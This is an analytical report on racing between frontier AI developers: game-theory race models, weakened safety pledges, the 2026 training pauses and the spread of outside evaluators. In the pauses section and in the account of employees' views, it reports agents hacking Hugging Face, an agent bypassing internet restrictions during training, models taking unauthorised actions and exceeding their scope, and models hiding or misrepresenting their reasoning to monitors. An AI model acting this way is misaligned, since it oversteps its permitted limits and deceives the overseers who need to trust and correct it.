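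Even if the companies could coordinate perfectly, they might choose to race. Suppose the yearly risk of disaster is constant once AI gets ahead of safety research. The payoff formulas of Fudenberg and Koh then imply that both companies prefer keeping pace with safety research if this risk is at least

(1 − *g*) × *h*,

where *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible AI development, and *h* is the growth rate of profits when both companies race. With *g* at one half and *h* at 10% a year, the threshold is 5%. At 4%, both companies prefer racing, although it would give them a 55% chance of disaster within 20 years. Distrust doesn't cause this result. The companies race because they count only their own profits, not the harm to everyone else.

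Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model because a company that develops a stronger AI in secret can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found ignorance safest, but in their model teams choose once and can't react to one another. Ignorance there removes one reason to cut precautions. In a longer race, companies need information about one another to notice when someone has stopped holding back.

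### How strong is the incentive to hurry?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate two reasons labs race: arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, and each lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Gan models the period between AI that can automate AI engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

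A racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard (roughly, the accumulated risk of catastrophe) by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *N* is the number of labs, and *r* is the fraction of their value that future gains lose when delayed by a month. *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, *r* of 0.25%, *κ* of 0.075 and *π* of one half, each lab would accept a month's delay only if it reduced risk by about 8.3 percentage points. If a rule bound all three, they would accept the delay for a reduction of just 0.25 points, because none would lose its place by waiting.

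In Gan's main scenario, racing labs get through the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario and chooses *κ* so that the labs race at that speed. The calculation shows how strong the prize would have to be to explain such a race. The prize accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over two ways of calculating its share, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe in the race is 25% instead of 75%.

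In Gan's model, adding competitors also raises the chance of catastrophe, from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan assumes here that the industry's total hazard at a given pace stays the same however many labs there are. If each lab instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, the labs may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five labs.

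Extra safety work reduces risk less than it otherwise would because labs use some of the added safety to go faster. If every lab uses 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, racing risk falls from 75% to about 54%. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to about 4%. One lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule, since its rivals slow down only partly. This makes it easier to defend Anthropic's position that it will slow down only if the industry does, but no lab would slow down first if they all took that position.

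Gan's case for slowing down depends on researchers using the extra time to learn how to make AI safer. If they learn nothing, delay only exposes the world to dangerous systems for longer, and in Gan's model even a common rule would not slow the labs. Someone who expects safety research to make little progress without more advanced AI systems could accept Gan's reasoning and still oppose slowing down.

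### How well do the assumptions fit the industry?

The AI race has no obvious finish line so far, and different companies keep taking the lead. Askell and colleagues note that a race without an end still rewards speed if being ahead is valuable, although companies that enter later can sometimes do better by learning from the leader's research. Companies will act as if a finish line exists, whether or not one does, if they expect AI to automate AI research soon and expect the first company to achieve this to gain a permanent lead.

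Some safety work, such as training a model to follow instructions, also improves the product, so safety doesn't always slow a developer down. Race models, which assume a trade-off between safety and speed, better describe precautions such as spending a month testing whether an AI model can help make a biological weapon. Such tests take time and staff, and few customers will choose a model because of them.

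The models also simplify who gets hurt. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a disaster harms every team equally, but when a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, most of the damage falls on that customer and the companies involved. In a real catastrophe, most of the victims would be people outside the industry. The models leave these people out, so even the outcome that is best for all the companies may be much too risky for the public.

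Armstrong and colleagues leave out law and liability. Drug companies also gain from getting to market early, and Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason these companies don't race to the bottom on safety is that regulation, lawsuits and customers have made carelessness expensive. AI developers face some of the same pressures, and laws such as California's SB 53 add to them. But liability works poorly for the worst accidents, since a company can't pay more than it owns. Companies and regulators also find it hard to measure how dangerous an AI system is.

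### When customers value reliability

Customers can reward caution if they find out which companies are careless. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds in which companies divide the market in proportion to their speed. In each round, customers may discover that a company has ignored precautions and refuse to use its product.

Suppose two companies share a market worth 10 per round, precautions cost 1, and a careless company moves 1.5 times as fast. If both are careful, each earns 4. A company that cuts precautions against a careful rival earns 6 if customers don't find out and nothing if they do. By the paper's payoff formulas, caution earns more per round against a careful rival if the chance of discovery is above one in three. Against a careless rival, the chance only has to be above about 18%, because the careful company takes the whole market when customers catch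 the other one. This example leaves out the model's final prize for winning the race, which would raise both thresholds.

Competition can even lead companies to spend more on safety than they would if they decided together. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers a developer that supplies a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Each agency can pay for extra safety training, which reduces accidents and therefore costs. Lower costs let it take sales from its rivals, so competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The wish to take a rival's business leads to care here, rather than haste as in Gan's model, because accidents directly affect an agency's costs.

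Tsoy finds a weaker incentive for the developer that supplies the AI. Its safety work benefits all the agencies, but it can't collect the full value of that work through its fees, so it may invest too little. Tsoy's main model has only one developer and covers ordinary errors rather than catastrophes. The analysis gives good reason to expect competing businesses to demand reliable AI, but not to expect developers to guard against a disaster that none of their customers has experienced.

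### When one company's accident hurts them all

An accident at one developer could damage the others if customers lose trust in AI generally or governments restrict the whole industry. Suppose there are four developers, and an accident would cost the one responsible $10 billion and each of the others $6 billion. One of them could save $200 million by skipping a test, which would raise the chance of an accident by one percentage point. Skipping the test adds only $100 million to its own expected losses, so it skips the test. But this adds $280 million to the expected losses of all four combined, so the industry would be better off if the developer ran the test, and a single company that owned all four businesses would run it.

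If an accident at one company drove frightened customers to other developers, careful rivals would benefit and competition would reward caution. When an accident harms every developer, this reward is weaker, because careful companies suffer for a rival's mistake. But the shared harm also gives each company a reason to watch the others. Askell and colleagues point to the American nuclear industry, where companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and spread good practice. The institute is generally considered more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, perhaps because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose meaningful sanctions.

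Companies that compete repeatedly should find restraint easier, because they can build trust and retaliate against a rival that cheats. Askell and colleagues therefore think that models in which companies compete only once are probably too pessimistic. However, a company has little reason to fear retaliation if it expects to gain an unbeatable lead, and a catastrophe could leave nobody to retaliate.

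In theory, developers that compete repeatedly will work hard to prevent faults that their customers notice. They are more likely to neglect precautions that take time and guard against rare disasters, because customers seldom see these precautions and the company would bear only part of the loss from a disaster. Companies should be most tempted to drop them when rivals are close and the next model seems likely to decide which company wins.

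## Has competition weakened the companies' safety commitments?

Competition has weakened the leading developers' safety commitments, but its effect on their behavior is less clear. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all softened their pledges to stop if a model became too dangerous, and some had made their precautions depend partly on what rivals did. Yet between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly interrupted training or held back models while competitors kept releasing theirs.

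### How the pledges changed

In their early safety frameworks, the companies promised to stop training or release if the required precautions weren't ready. Later versions added clauses that let a developer relax its precautions because of what rivals do. The table compares an early promise from each company with its later position.

| Developer | Early promise | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023: release no model rated above "medium" risk after safeguards, and stop developing any rated above "high" | April 2025: may lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
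| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put release or development on hold, or add other protections, if a model reaches a danger threshold before its safeguards are ready | February 2025: may adopt some safeguards only if other developers adopt similar ones |
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training if safety measures fall behind | February 2026: delay for as long as it has a significant lead; otherwise match strict precautions if rivals take them too |
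| Meta | February 2025: stop developing a model that reaches "critical" risk | Mid-2026: a weaker pledge, in the judgement of the Future of Life Institute |

When OpenAI announced the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released such a system. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Under the same version, OpenAI would still halt development of a model at the highest risk level until it had worked out suitable safeguards.

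Google DeepMind argued in its *Frontier Safety Framework* that some safeguards do little for society unless all the relevant developers adopt them. This is a fair point about protecting model weights. If a thief can steal an equally capable model from a company with poor security, Google's better security prevents little harm. The argument is weaker for precautions against a model escaping its developer's control, because each uncontrolled model adds its own danger.

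Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* had a similar effect without mentioning competitors. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model could count as less dangerous once a rival's model offered the same help.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called these changes a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". One of them, Stuart Russell, said the companies were now planning to release systems even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe. His claim goes further than the published clauses, which allow weaker precautions in some circumstances but don't commit any company to an unsafe release.

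### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic's original policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required the company to apply the next level's safeguards if a model passed a set capability threshold. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the company said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate measures.

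Anthropic's old pledge imposed a general duty to stop, but even before 2026 it had exceptions, including one based on competitors' conduct. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. From October 2024, it could also lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act.

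Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors" sets out when Anthropic promises to go beyond its own plan. If it is confident that the other relevant developers are taking the stricter precautions, it will take them too. If it has a significant lead, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses that lead. These commitments do not require Anthropic to delay if its rivals are level with it and careless.

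This is close to the leader's best strategy in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, which is to take as many safety precautions as it can without losing its lead. Judging by public rankings, the condition would seldom apply, because leads in them are small and usually last only weeks. Anthropic may be further ahead with models it hasn't released, but outsiders can't easily check that.

Biological weapons show how the new division works in practice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, recommends that the industry protect models that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new weapon so well that even a well-funded team could not bypass the safeguards or steal the weights. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which it designed mainly against people with modest skills and resources, to more uses. It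 expects to meet its own recommendation for less dangerous models, which could help people with modest skills and resources make known weapons.

The policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to cross it is for the pace of progress to double, with automation as a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, better methods and more computing power together have the effect of a ninefold increase in computing power in a year. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, making the effect 81-fold. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that in November 2026, after reviewing Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought AI's help was much of the reason. Its measure is narrower than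 the policy's, so the estimate doesn't establish that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but the company may be close. Crossing it would lead to external review of the company's risk reports, but not an automatic pause.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' answer

When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it said its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

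The company also complained of an "anti-regulatory political climate" and said it might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. It cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A firm promise to wait for such protection could mean stopping for years.

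Anthropic makes the argument about rivals most clearly in Version 3.4. It writes that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the firmer promise because it expected the problem, before any rival had forced it to.

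Critics reply that a promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company. They argue that if Anthropic had always meant its pledge to depend on rivals, it could have said so prominently from the start. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard any lab's safety promise as worthless. He also relays the question of why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

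Anthropic's new policy gives outsiders more information to judge the company by, including more of its reasoning, but less assurance about when it will stop. The company must publish risk reports every three to six months and describe in them any gap between its own measures and its recommendations for the industry. It also publishes safety goals and grades its progress towards them, though it says these goals are not "hard commitments".

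### Shortened tests and late reports

A developer can also weaken a commitment by doing less of what it promised, without changing the wording. In April 2025, *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, 2025), a Financial Times article, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure, and one GPT-4 tester said some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and was confident in its methods. Automation can speed up tests with fixed questions, but it helps less when testers need time to discover what to ask.

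Some safety reports came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short form of system card, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental, according to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card because it didn't consider the model part of the frontier, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, rejected the claim that the company had run no tests for dangerous abilities.

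Late reports are weaker evidence of competitive pressure than short tests, because a company saves little time by delaying the publication of results it already has. But a developer can narrow a promise without revising it by giving a model a label such as "experimental". In 2026, OpenAI and Google still gave outside testers little time with new models.

### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

There is also evidence of developers accepting delays under pressure. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report, rivals were hurrying out their own models and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed, without knowing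 how long that would be. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it.

The pauses of 2026 were longer, and most followed accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. OpenAI still began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after putting the model in its highest risk category for hacking, but restricted the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 only two days before Astra, so the pause did not put OpenAI far behind.

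*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. According to Anthropic, the pause covered only its riskier reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's pause in September was broader. On 20 September one of its agents got around internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, such as those for running code or browsing websites. The Associated Press linked the decision to earlier incidents in which agents had probed government websites.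 OpenAI set no end date, saying it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

That month OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, so OpenAI gave up a new product just as its rivals were introducing theirs. But OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of November, so it went without a new product for only weeks.

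Shelving a finished model is stronger evidence of caution than pausing one stage of training, because the company has already paid to build it. Still, few businesses want an agent that ignores the limits they set, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back.

### Anthropic's decisions of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced several delays at Anthropic. The company moved pre-training of its next model back six weeks, from November to January (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that catch misuse, and limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Some reports confused these delays. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), for example,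 describes a six-week delay in release.

Amodei said no incident prompted the pre-training delay. If so, it differs from the summer's pauses, which responded to known failures. Anthropic also acted without any promise from rivals to do the same, although it had written that it could not commit to the strictest precautions alone. The company is using the time to secure its systems and move staff. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that dozens of technical employees had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

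The delay exempts smaller research projects, so Anthropic will recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Even so, Amodei called six weeks substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. At the recent pace, six weeks of progress is worth roughly 1.6 points on the Epoch index. That is a small difference in ability, but the median leading model has stayed in front for only slightly longer than six weeks.

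The company's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, adding about $190 billion to its value, assuming roughly 13 billion shares. The rise can't all be credited to the delay, since Nolan notes that rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption had been circulating over the weekend. Many safety campaigners remained unimpressed. Shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that the company was not a safe AI lab.

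Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, so Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of what he recommends. *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, a Reuters report published by Global News, presents the gap as a sign of competitive pressure. At the recent pace, the leading model would often be overtaken within 60 days, so a developer that adopted a 60-day wait alone might fall behind before it could use its best model for research. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen its wait.

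### What employees told Axios

Some people inside the companies doubt that these precautions are enough. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the strongest internal models. The sources described models that hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

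The number of sources makes the report hard to dismiss, but it doesn't show what share of employees agree. The claim that executives will choose profit over safety is also a fear about future decisions. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned the delay to pre-training and said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Mills reports that people at both companies have discussed keeping the most powerful models internal. That would make the public safer from misuse, but the developer could still use those models to build stronger ones.

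### Why did the commitments change?

Anthropic cites rivals' progress, unworkable thresholds and government policy, and each could explain the weaker pledges. However, they would have led to different revisions. If ambiguous thresholds had been the only problem, Anthropic could have replaced them with safety arguments judged by outsiders and still promised to stop whenever an argument failed. It did move from thresholds towards arguments, but it also made stopping depend on its lead over rivals, a condition that competition can explain but flawed thresholds can't. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses also refer to what other developers do, so the companies' own texts are the most direct evidence that rivalry mattered.

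Government policy probably mattered too, though its effect is harder to separate from that of competition. A binding rule for every developer would remove most of the disadvantage of waiting, so a government that declines to regulate leaves the competitive pressure in place. Regulation can also weaken voluntary promises, because a law such as SB 53, which holds large developers to their published frameworks, gives them a reason to promise less. This explanation fits Anthropic poorly because, as Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the company wrote a separate document for SB 53.

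In June 2026, President Trump signed an order under which developers could let the government examine powerful models for up to 30 days before the models went to other trusted partners, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026). Anthropic revised its policy a month later and kept the appendix on competitors. This is only a partial test of whether competition explains the appendix, because the scheme was voluntary and a developer that took part still couldn't count on its rivals to wait. A binding law would be a better test, because if Anthropic kept its lead condition even then, competition would seem more like an excuse for the condition than the reason for it.

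Even without rivals, a company might want the freedom to release its models, because it has investors to satisfy and computing contracts to pay for. The pauses count somewhat against the idea that competition is only an excuse, since both companies accepted delays that no rival matched. They also show that the developers can be more cautious than they are willing to promise, but outsiders can't rely on a precaution that a company is free to drop.

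Competition very likely helped weaken the written pledges, and it is probably the main reason for Anthropic's lead condition. The evidence that it shortened OpenAI's tests in 2025 is fairly good, though it comes mostly from unnamed people. It is much less certain that competition has made the leading developers less careful overall. Their pauses became longer and more frequent in 2026, but the accidents that prompted most of them also became more frequent. Anthropic's pre-training delay is the main example of a costly precaution that didn't follow a failure.

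## How do safety practices spread from one developer to another?

Frontier developers adopt each other's safety practices quickly in name but more slowly in substance. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one. When Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI promised the same within hours. Anthropic's example had some influence in both cases, but governments and a shared fear of regulation probably explain much of the spread. The copies are often less demanding than the original.

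### The argument for a race to the top

The idea that one careful company can improve a whole industry is central to why Anthropic exists. Amodei (2023) told the US Senate that the company's precautions were far from perfect but that he hoped they would inspire others "to raise the bar even further". In his November 2026 essay, Amodei explains that by a "Race to the Top" he means that a developer can show that a responsible practice is workable, and that ordinary competition will then push its rivals to match it. He does not mean that Anthropic should build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

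He describes recruitment in more detail than any other channel. He asks recruits to pass a message to the companies they turned down. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that once a few have named the same practice, the practice spreads "almost without fail". He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate it because it happens in many separate conversations.

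The mechanism is plausible because good researchers are scarce. A rival that loses several of them over one practice can weigh adopting it against losing more. This should work better for easy precautions, such as publishing a policy, than for burdensome ones, such as delaying a model by six weeks. However, Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies, so outsiders can't check the claim. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that it can mislead companies. A candidate who wants to seem a good fit for Anthropic may cite a practice that didn't decide the matter, and the other company then overestimates its importance.

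### Other ways practices spread

Publishing a technique lets rivals use it without paying for the research. In his Senate testimony, Amodei gave the example of red teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to uncover bad behaviour. Anthropic had done early work on it, and it featured prominently in the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies had just made. Anthropic can claim only part of the credit, because armies and computer security firms used red teaming long before. Rivals must also choose to spend staff time and computing power on a published method, so methods that also improve the product should spread most easily.

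Employees carry practices with them when they change jobs. Someone who has built a system for monitoring AI agents at one company can build a similar one at the next, and will notice if the new employer has none. Anthropic's founders, for example, brought their experience from OpenAI. But well-known safety researchers have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic more often than the reverse, so job changes may concentrate expertise in one company more than they spread it.

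Customers, like recruits, can sometimes push one developer to adopt another's safety practices, according to Amodei. A bank that gets a promise about data protection from one developer can ask the next for the same promise before it signs. It is much less likely to ask whether the developer has tested its models for the ability to help with biological weapons.

After working with one developer, an evaluator can run the same test at another or demand the same access. METR initially only piloted informal pre-release procedures with companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, and had no formal arrangement with either, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. Governments then also began testing models from more than one developer. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and compared it with two OpenAI models. FedScoop's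 *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* notes that the American institute had testing agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Government testers can find faults a developer has missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates software for its user. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a method for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. Testers who have found such a fault in one company's product know to look for it in another's.

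Developers that already follow a safety practice can also ask governments to require it of everyone, including companies that neither recruits nor customers can persuade. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require safety frameworks and system cards, and proposes adding regular risk reports and independent evaluators. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent developers from choosing the most lenient one.

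A company gains an advantage when the law requires what it already does, because its rivals face most of the new costs. David Sacks, a former Trump official, has accused the leading labs of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The accusation has some merit, but it doesn't show that the rules are bad. Anthropic's proposal would also let a government agency block risky models, including Anthropic's own.

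### How safety frameworks spread

METR, an organization outside the AI companies, introduced the concept of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish their own frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), published that August, compared the only three detailed policies that existed before the summit.

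Four more companies later joined the Seoul commitments, for a total of twenty. By December 2025, twelve of them had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered on-device AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba appear on neither list.

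In the 2025 edition of *Common Elements*, METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine features.

| Feature | Frameworks with it, of 12 | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Precautions on release | 12 | – |
| Some form of accountability | 12 | – |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | – |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
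| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Set times for testing | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that try to draw out a model's full ability | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

METR began this comparison with the first three frameworks, so the table largely measures how closely the other nine resemble them. Together, those nine have 62 of a possible 81 features, or about 77%. Meta, G42 and Microsoft match the first three on every feature. The missing features are mostly ones that could stop a company from doing something or force it to test harder.

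The frameworks also cover many of the same dangers. Eleven cover biological or chemical weapons and eleven cover hacking, but only six mention AI that automates AI research. Some of the thresholds for biological or chemical weapons are nearly the same. Anthropic's is whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use such weapons, with an undergraduate science degree given as an example of that background. OpenAI's refers to "novice" actors with a basic relevant background, and one of Microsoft's refers to a medium-skilled person with a scientific education.

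Companies with similar thresholds can still reach opposite conclusions about the same ability in their models, because they measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. Meta's wording allows the baseline to include rivals' models as well.

METR records whether a framework includes a feature, not whether the feature works. It counts all twelve frameworks as having accountability because each includes some stated intention to set up oversight. But reviewers for the AI Safety Index later found no decision-maker or oversight body named in xAI's framework.

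Lawmakers then made parts of this voluntary practice compulsory. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also requires one, and Illinois's SB 315 will add yearly compliance audits from 2028. SB 53 lets each developer define its own thresholds, so it cannot force a company to adopt a strict framework.

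The European Union's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with its AI law, is more specific. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. This rule resembles Anthropic's original promise to define each level of protection before reaching the one below it. Obsolete found that promise missing from the company's later policy. European regulators may not have taken the idea from Anthropic, but the example shows how a rule can keep a precaution in place after a company has loosened its own version.

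### How embedded evaluators spread

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September. He wanted them to verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The comparison overstates their independence, because an AI company, unlike a bank, chooses who evaluates it.

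The heads of other leading AI companies responded to Amodei's essay the day it appeared, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The essay was published at 10 a.m. in Washington, and Musk wrote about an hour later that "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m., Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development. He also pledged to give evaluators "employee-like access". Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay's direction at 7 p.m. but said the details needed to be worked out.

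On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. Each company promised to have an external auditor or evaluator assess whether its safeguards work. This is a weaker promise than Altman's, because a brief visit from an auditor could satisfy it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The Accord's text, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, says it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

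The companies then had to settle what evaluators could see and publish. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help criminals or competitors. An evaluator can examine that material privately and publish conclusions about the risk.

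Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to the original promise. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to redactions. OpenAI announced its first four evaluators on 16 November, and their terms, collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), are narrower than METR's.

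| Developer | Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Assess the company's risks, incidents and practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Review the section of a risk report on biological and chemical weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Check whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Four months; free discussion only with pre-approved staff |
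| OpenAI | METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; narrower than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only internally |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analyse the inside of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

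Depending on the task, OpenAI's evaluators get access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo can explain in its reports how redactions affect its conclusions, but it can't publish something an OpenAI employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

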